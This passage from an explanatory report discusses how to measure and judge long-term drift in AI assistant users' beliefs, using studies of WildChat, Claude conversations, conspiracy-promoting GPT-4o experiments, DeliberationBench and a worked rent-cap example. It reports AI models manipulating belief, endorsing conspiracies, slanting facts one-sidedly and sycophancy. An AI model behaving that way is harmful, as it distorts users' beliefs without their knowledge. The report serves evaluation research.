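where *T* is the number of concepts in the tree and *Tᵤᵥ* is the number on the smallest branch that holds two randomly chosen concepts, *u* and *v*. If a tree has 10,000 concepts and every pair meets on a branch of 100, *D* is 0.5. It is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

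For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The researchers looked for sudden bends in these trends on the three dates when WildChat moved to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a bend on such a date suggests the update caused it. On their main measure, diversity turned downward at all three dates. They also followed the most active 1% of users. In this group, diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but the fall was significant on only two.

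Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, and it rests on only three dates. Users might also bring different tasks to a newer model. In the analysis of individual users, the busiest internet addresses in WildChat may be shared networks rather than single people.

More fundamentally, the variety of subjects is a poor measure of belief. If a thousand people argued with a chatbot about the rent cap and each took a different position, their messages would still score low on diversity. People could also raise many subjects while coming to agree on every one. An evaluator would need to score the opinions in the messages too, and even then could mistake a change in who uses the chatbot for a change in what its users think.

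In other logs, researchers can see more clearly what is happening to a person, but only within one conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. A model graded the risk in each conversation from none to severe. It rated the risk of distorted beliefs as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind.

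The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misguided action in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to say so. Grading errors could also make the figures too high. Five false alarms per 10,000 conversations would account for the whole 0.048%. In a check of the main severity grades, over 95% were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this test is too loose to rule out so few errors.

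In most of the patterns the researchers found, the risk of distorted belief grew as the conversation went on. That may be drift, but privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether the same person came back the next week with a stronger belief. They also couldn't tell what the person had believed beforehand or would have come to believe without Claude.

In a separate analysis of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models. The researchers don't attribute the rise to those models, because the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users also rated these riskier conversations positively more often than average, so a company can't rely on ratings to reveal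 the problem.

### Access to data and users' privacy

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways to study people's long-term use of AI. Controlled trials can isolate the effect of one AI behaviour, such as sycophancy, but they usually last only weeks, participants drop out, and people who know researchers are watching may act differently. Field studies cover a wide range of people in ordinary use, but can't separate the AI's influence from outside events. Researchers can use simulations to explore harmful conversations without exposing anyone to them, but simulated users become unrealistic over long periods, can fall into stereotypes, and can't reveal risks absent from the model's training data.

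They recommend combining the three because each has gaps that the others can help fill. They classify field studies as observational, but the feed experiments show that researchers can also assign treatments at random in the field. A held-back group of chatbot users would likewise let researchers make a trial's comparison during ordinary use, and the comparison could run for years.

The main obstacle is access, since the companies that run chatbots hold most of the records of long-term use. In the 2020 election project, the lead academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. But the work depended on Meta's systems, and on election day and the day before, a technical fault in those systems weakened the treatment in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, which gave them more independence but a smaller sample.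 They had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used, and X could have changed its algorithm during the study without telling them.

For chatbots, Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers build a browser extension that alters the replies people see. For a random half of volunteers, it could replace a slanted answer about rents with a neutral one. But a second model would have to rewrite the replies, and it may be slanted too. The extension would also miss conversations on phones and might slow down every reply.

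Measuring drift also conflicts with privacy, because it means following the same person for months and linking their conversations to their opinions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may reveal more in free text than they agreed to share, even after researchers remove their names. They recommend protections such as *local differential privacy*, which adds random noise to data before it leaves the user's device. In a simple version, the device flips a coin before answering whether a user supports the rent cap. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it sends a random yes or no. Nobody can be sure what any one person thinks, but researchers can still estimate the share of users who support the cap. If opinion is evenly split, they need four times as many people to get the same precision as they would without the noise.

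A held-back group avoids much of this conflict. The company can assign users to versions at random and give an independent survey firm only a code for each person's group. The firm can then compare the groups' beliefs without reading anyone's conversations, and the company never needs to see an individual's answers.

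## Judging whether a measured drift is harmful

A user who learns that rent caps in other cities often exempt new buildings may change her mind about caps, and few people would call that harm. Since learning changes beliefs too, an evaluator who has measured a drift still has to judge whether it is harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Akbulut and colleagues test whether influence deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason. That test suits scams, but it would not flag a slight lean that nobody intended, however far users drift. Other proposals test the change in belief itself.

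### Whether beliefs become more accurate

The simplest test is whether users end up closer to the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 0–100 scale when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when arguing for it. The two shifts were almost the same size, but an automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false, so the first generally moved people toward the truth and the second away from it. Participants could not make this distinction themselves. They rated the AI that argued for the theories higher for new information and quality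 of argument, and considered both versions about equally unbiased.

An evaluator has to check the accuracy of both the AI's statements and users' beliefs. In another of the experiments, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. Only 5.9% of the checkable claims it made for the theories were then clearly false, but it still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points.

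This test is limited because many questions have no right answer, such as whether a city should cap rents. Some related questions do have answers, such as how much building slowed in cities with caps. But an assistant could pass the test by teaching only true facts that favour the cap. Its users would know more about rents but would have heard only one side. A better version of the test would check whether users learned facts that support each side.

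### Whether users would endorse the change

Researchers might also ask a user to accept or reject the change once she knows how it came about. Costello and colleagues came close to testing this. They told participants that the AI had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

People seem to have rejected the change, but the correction was also persuasive, and the researchers measured its effect only in the misled group. People who heard only arguments against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point, so some of the misleading conversation's effect may have remained after the correction. An evaluator can test for this by giving users of a neutral assistant the same explanation and arguments, then checking whether the two groups still differ.

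People who know that something is trying to persuade them also treat good arguments differently. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced the chatbot's effect by 6.7 points on a 0–100 scale, or by an estimated 8.6 points among people who took in the disclosure. Participants may have recognized weak arguments, or they may have discounted sound ones because of their source.

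People can sincerely endorse a view that an assistant steered them towards. The writers in *Reactive Writers* accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Someone who changed her mind after reading five good reasons for a rent cap will probably stand by the change if an evaluator tells her only that the assistant favours one side. The evaluator also needs to show her the reasons the assistant left out.

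### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares AI's influence with that of a process many people already regard as fair, the *deliberative poll*. In these polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the survey again. An evaluator can use this comparison without deciding which way opinion ought to move, as long as people agree that the process is legitimate.

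The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. Thirty-six of the proposals concerned how AI chatbots should behave, and the others covered taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

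The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. When people discussed a policy topic, the model's only hidden instruction was not to reveal its name, so the study is a better guide to ordinary use than most persuasion experiments. Conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who discussed policy said the model had changed their views.

Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The association was significant for the questions on American politics (*p* = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (*p* = 0.01). It was not significant in the travel group (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26), and Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issue caused the match. But the travel group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. A direct test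 of the difference between the groups would have been more convincing.

An association across proposals is also a lenient standard. A model could match the polls just as well by this measure if it moved people three times as far as deliberation did, or if it added the same push in favour of every proposal.

The AI conversations did not reduce polarisation as the deliberative polls had. The polls reduced the spread of opinions by 0.13 points, while the AI conversations increased it by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly in the AI conversations (+0.03, *p* = 0.71). The increase in spread was significant compared with people's earlier answers but not compared with the travel group (*p* = 0.07), so it is safer to say that the conversations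 failed to bring people together than that they drove them apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause but did not test it. A simpler possibility is that people in a deliberative poll discuss the issues with opponents, unlike people talking alone with a chatbot.

The six models had similar effects, although participants rated them very differently and liked GPT-5 least. About 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so only large differences in effect would have shown up.

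Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge limits to using deliberative polls as the standard. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. The polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. All the participants were American, and the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy. An AI might also inform people better than a deliberative poll does, in which case a mismatch would count in its favour. They therefore recommend investigating large mismatches one at a time, with particular concern for any that benefit the model's developer, and they advise against training models to score well.

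The experiment measured single conversations, but the same comparison would work at the end of a long trial. For the rent cap, a city could run a deliberative poll. If residents' answers before and after the poll correlated at 0.8, a sample of 500 would measure the average shift to within about 0.06 SD. If informed residents moved towards the cap about as far as the assistant's users had, the users' drift would look much more like learning.

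### Whether the range of views narrows

Each user might have good reasons for their new opinions even as opinions across the population become less varied. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns of "manufactured consensus", in which small nudges, such as a selective choice of facts, compound into a large influence. The tilt that Tsirtsis and colleagues describe would reduce variety because it pulls every opinion towards one point. When their *m* is 0.9, the opinions in the edited texts are 10% less spread out than the writers' own.

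Assistants that adapt to their users could give tenants and landlords different accounts of the same policy if each group uses its own side's vocabulary. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), swapping one side's term for the other's, with the question otherwise unchanged, reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones.

The range of views is the weakest of the four tests of harm. Opinions converge when everyone learns the same fact, and deliberative polls also narrow the range, which their supporters count as a benefit. The range can also widen because people who had never considered a question have begun to form a view. A change in the range is worth reporting mainly as a reason to look for its cause.

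### Why values are harder than facts

If an assistant changes how a user weighs a tenant's security against an owner's freedom, no fact can show whether her view is now more accurate. Asking whether she endorses the change is circular, because she will judge it by her new values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points to two questions that an evaluator would have to answer first: which changes of value are legitimate, and what counts as a person's welfare when the person changes.

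One way to judge whether a drift is harmful is to consult the wishes the user had beforehand. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) distinguishes *meta-preferences*, which are about what one's preferences should be, from preferences about how they form. A user might want to care less about money but not want a chatbot to cause that change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a system should learn such wishes instead of avoiding all influence, because people often consent to having their preferences changed. An evaluator could ask about these wishes in the first survey of a trial. However, many participants will never have thought about them, and the assistant may change them too.

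*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) instead compares people's preferences with how they would have changed without the recommender. This measures influence well but harm poorly, since people can also become crueller without one. Deliberation is also a less reliable guide here. According to Hewitt and colleagues, it can reduce polarisation on complex policies, but not on questions that mainly symbolise identity.

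An evaluator can usually do no more than report the size and direction of a shift in values, alongside what participants said beforehand about whether they wanted such a change.

### What a small shift does to a population

The eight-week trial of stealth persuasion found an average shift of 0.034 SD, which is less than one point on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25. If opinions in a population follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the midpoint, and everyone's opinion shifts up by 0.034 SD, about 1.4 people in every 100 cross the midpoint. The share above it rises from 50% to Φ(0.034), or 51.4%, where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of SDs.

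The share of the population more than two SD above the midpoint grows from 2.28% to 2.47%, a relative increase of about 8%. The table compares this with the running example's drift and with the effect of one overt conversation in the same trial.

| Shift towards the cap | People per 100 who cross the midpoint | Group more than 2 SD in favour | Group more than 2 SD against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 SD | 1.4 | +8% | −8% |
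| 0.12 SD | 4.8 | +32% | −25% |
| 0.36 SD | 14 | +122% | −60% |

Among a million users, a shift of 0.034 SD would move about 13,600 people across the midpoint and add 1,900 to the strongest supporters. If all of them voted, the gap between the two sides would change by 2.7 percentage points, enough to decide a close referendum. But each of those 13,600 people was already within one scale point of the middle and moved only slightly.

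The 8% figure needs the same care, because it is a large proportion of a small group. A lean also shrinks the extreme group on the other side, so the total number of people with extreme views hardly changes. Sycophancy of the same strength would enlarge both extreme groups by about 8% without moving anyone across the midpoint.

Real opinions don't follow a bell curve exactly. On the trial's two-option question, the shifts of 0.034 and 0.36 SD were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, where the table gives 1.4 and 14. Evaluators should count the people on each side directly when they can.

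### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists disagree about how seriously to take effects of this size. The classic argument for taking them seriously comes from Robert Abelson, who calculated in 1985 that the correlation between a baseball player's skill and the result of a single turn at bat was only 0.056. But over a season of about 550 turns, a player who gets a hit 30% of the time will have 165 hits and a player who gets one 20% of the time will have 110, a difference worth millions of dollars in salary.

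Funder and Ozer (2019) build on this example in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*. They conclude that a correlation of 0.05 is very small for explaining a single event but may have real consequences "in the not-very long run". Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) argue in *Small Effects* that complex psychological phenomena probably have many causes, so researchers should expect each cause to have a small effect. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of 0.10 SD between two groups of equal size, which is ten times the effect of the single nudge in the running example.

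Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, object that psychologists are starting to treat every small effect as important. Of the 48 papers that had cited Götz and colleagues by early 2022, 31 did so to justify an effect's importance, and none considered reasons why it might not matter. An effect can grow through repetition or when people pass it on to friends, but it can also shrink as people get used to it, push back against it, or return to a set point, as happiness often does after good or bad news. Anvari and colleagues want anyone who claims that an effect will grow to name the mechanisms that could enlarge it and those that could counteract it, and to say how to test the claim.

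In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) likewise ask for evidence. They also criticise a common example of a small effect that matters, the correlation of 0.03 between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack. Wearing a bulletproof vest would also show a tiny correlation with survival if a study included millions of people who were never shot. The small correlation hides a large effect on a few people, a pattern that Primbs and colleagues argue is rare in psychological studies. Studies of AI assistants may well show it, because most users never raise the question at issue and a few raise it constantly.

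More recently, *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* showed statistically that Abelson's result depends on assumptions that psychological research is unlikely to meet. Long-term effects can be smaller than immediate ones even without habituation.

For AI nudges, sceptics who doubt that small effects add up have the better argument. A hit in baseball stays on the scoreboard, but the effect of an AI's answer fades, and trials so far have not found the large drifts that simple addition would predict. Funder and Ozer accept that some effects don't build up, but point out that their consequences still can. They imagine a worker whose job leaves her slightly more likely to quarrel with her spouse each evening. She recovers every night, but two years of extra quarrels may damage the marriage. Similarly, a slant in an assistant's answers could influence every petition or vote that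 happens while people are using it, even if its effect on each person fades within days.

The dispute over whether effects accumulate matters most to an evaluator who has tested single answers and wants to predict a year's drift. An evaluator who has measured the drift after a year doesn't need to assume this, and only has to decide whether the total is too large.

### A hazard index without a denominator

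Toxicologists would judge harm by dividing the exposure by an acceptable level, as the hazard index does, but nobody has agreed on an acceptable level of drift. People who argue about pesticide limits at least agree that nerve damage is bad, whereas half the city might welcome a shift towards a rent cap. A no-observed-effect level can't serve as the limit, because it depends on the size of the study. The EU's AI Act refers to significant harm but doesn't quantify it. The running example's drift of 0.12 SD gives an index of 1.2 if the limit is 0.10 SD but 0.6 if it is 0.20 SD, so whether the drift counts as harmful depends on the limit chosen.

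A company or regulator could still set a limit in advance and explain it. Primbs and colleagues list the smallest effect that matters as one benchmark researchers can use, and one way to find it is to look at consequences. Suppose local referendums in the city are often decided by four percentage points. Two voters in every 100 changing sides would reverse such a result, and in an evenly divided city a drift of 0.05 SD would switch that many. The limit should apply to the top of the confidence interval, not the estimate. Otherwise a company could pass by running a study too small to show anything clearly. People will dispute any such number, but publishing it before the study prevents the company from choosing one that its results already meet.

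*Comparison with ordinary media* avoids inventing a number for how much drift is harmful. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite an essay by Ben Tappin (2026) whose title says that whether chatbots are harmful or beneficial "depends what would've happened otherwise". Newspapers and broadcasters shift opinion too. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) says that recent long-term studies support the idea that media influence attitudes and behaviour, and cites research by Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof on tabloid campaigns and Euroscepticism in England. If an assistant moves people less than a year of reading a partisan newspaper does, the assistant is hard to single out as dangerous. But the newspaper may also do harm, and its readers usually know its politics. Newspapers also lean in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out across a country, while one popular assistant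 pushes all its users the same way.

For now, the most defensible choice is probably to set a low limit and have the evaluator apply the tests of accuracy, endorsement and deliberation when a drift crosses it. Crossing the limit would not count as proof of harm. This approach relies least on a number that nobody can fully justify. It also gives a company an excuse to keep studying a lean it could simply remove, so the plan should include a deadline for acting.

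### A sample finding

Suppose the company in the running example follows three groups of 2,000 people for a year. One group uses the leaning assistant, one uses a neutral version and one uses a search engine. Before the study, the company says it will investigate if the top of the interval for drift exceeds 0.05 SD, and will correct the lean within a month if the tests suggest that users are not simply learning. The city also holds a deliberative poll of 500 residents. With these further invented results, the evaluator's finding might read:

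Over a year, the assistant's lean moved its users 0.12 SD towards a rent cap compared with the neutral version (95% interval 0.08 to 0.16), or three points on a 0–100 scale. If opinion is evenly divided, that puts about five more people in every 100 on the side of the cap (three to six). Users of the leaning version moved 0.22 SD in total, but users of the neutral version also moved 0.10 SD, probably because rents rose. Compared with using a search engine, the drift was 0.05 SD (0.01 to 0.09). Supporters and opponents did not measurably move apart (signed shift 0.00 SD, −0.04 to 0.04). The drift crossed the threshold for investigation, which found that users of the leaning version knew more facts in favour of the cap than users of the neutral version, but no more facts against it. After both groups read the arguments that the assistant tended to omit, the difference between them fell to 0.03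 SD (−0.01 to 0.07). Residents in the deliberative poll moved 0.02 SD away from the cap (0.08 away to 0.04 towards). These results suggest that most of the drift came from one-sided information and that better-informed users would not have shared it. The company should correct the lean within a month. The study was too small to establish whether the heaviest users moved further than the rest, and it cannot show whether the drift would have continued to grow in a second year.
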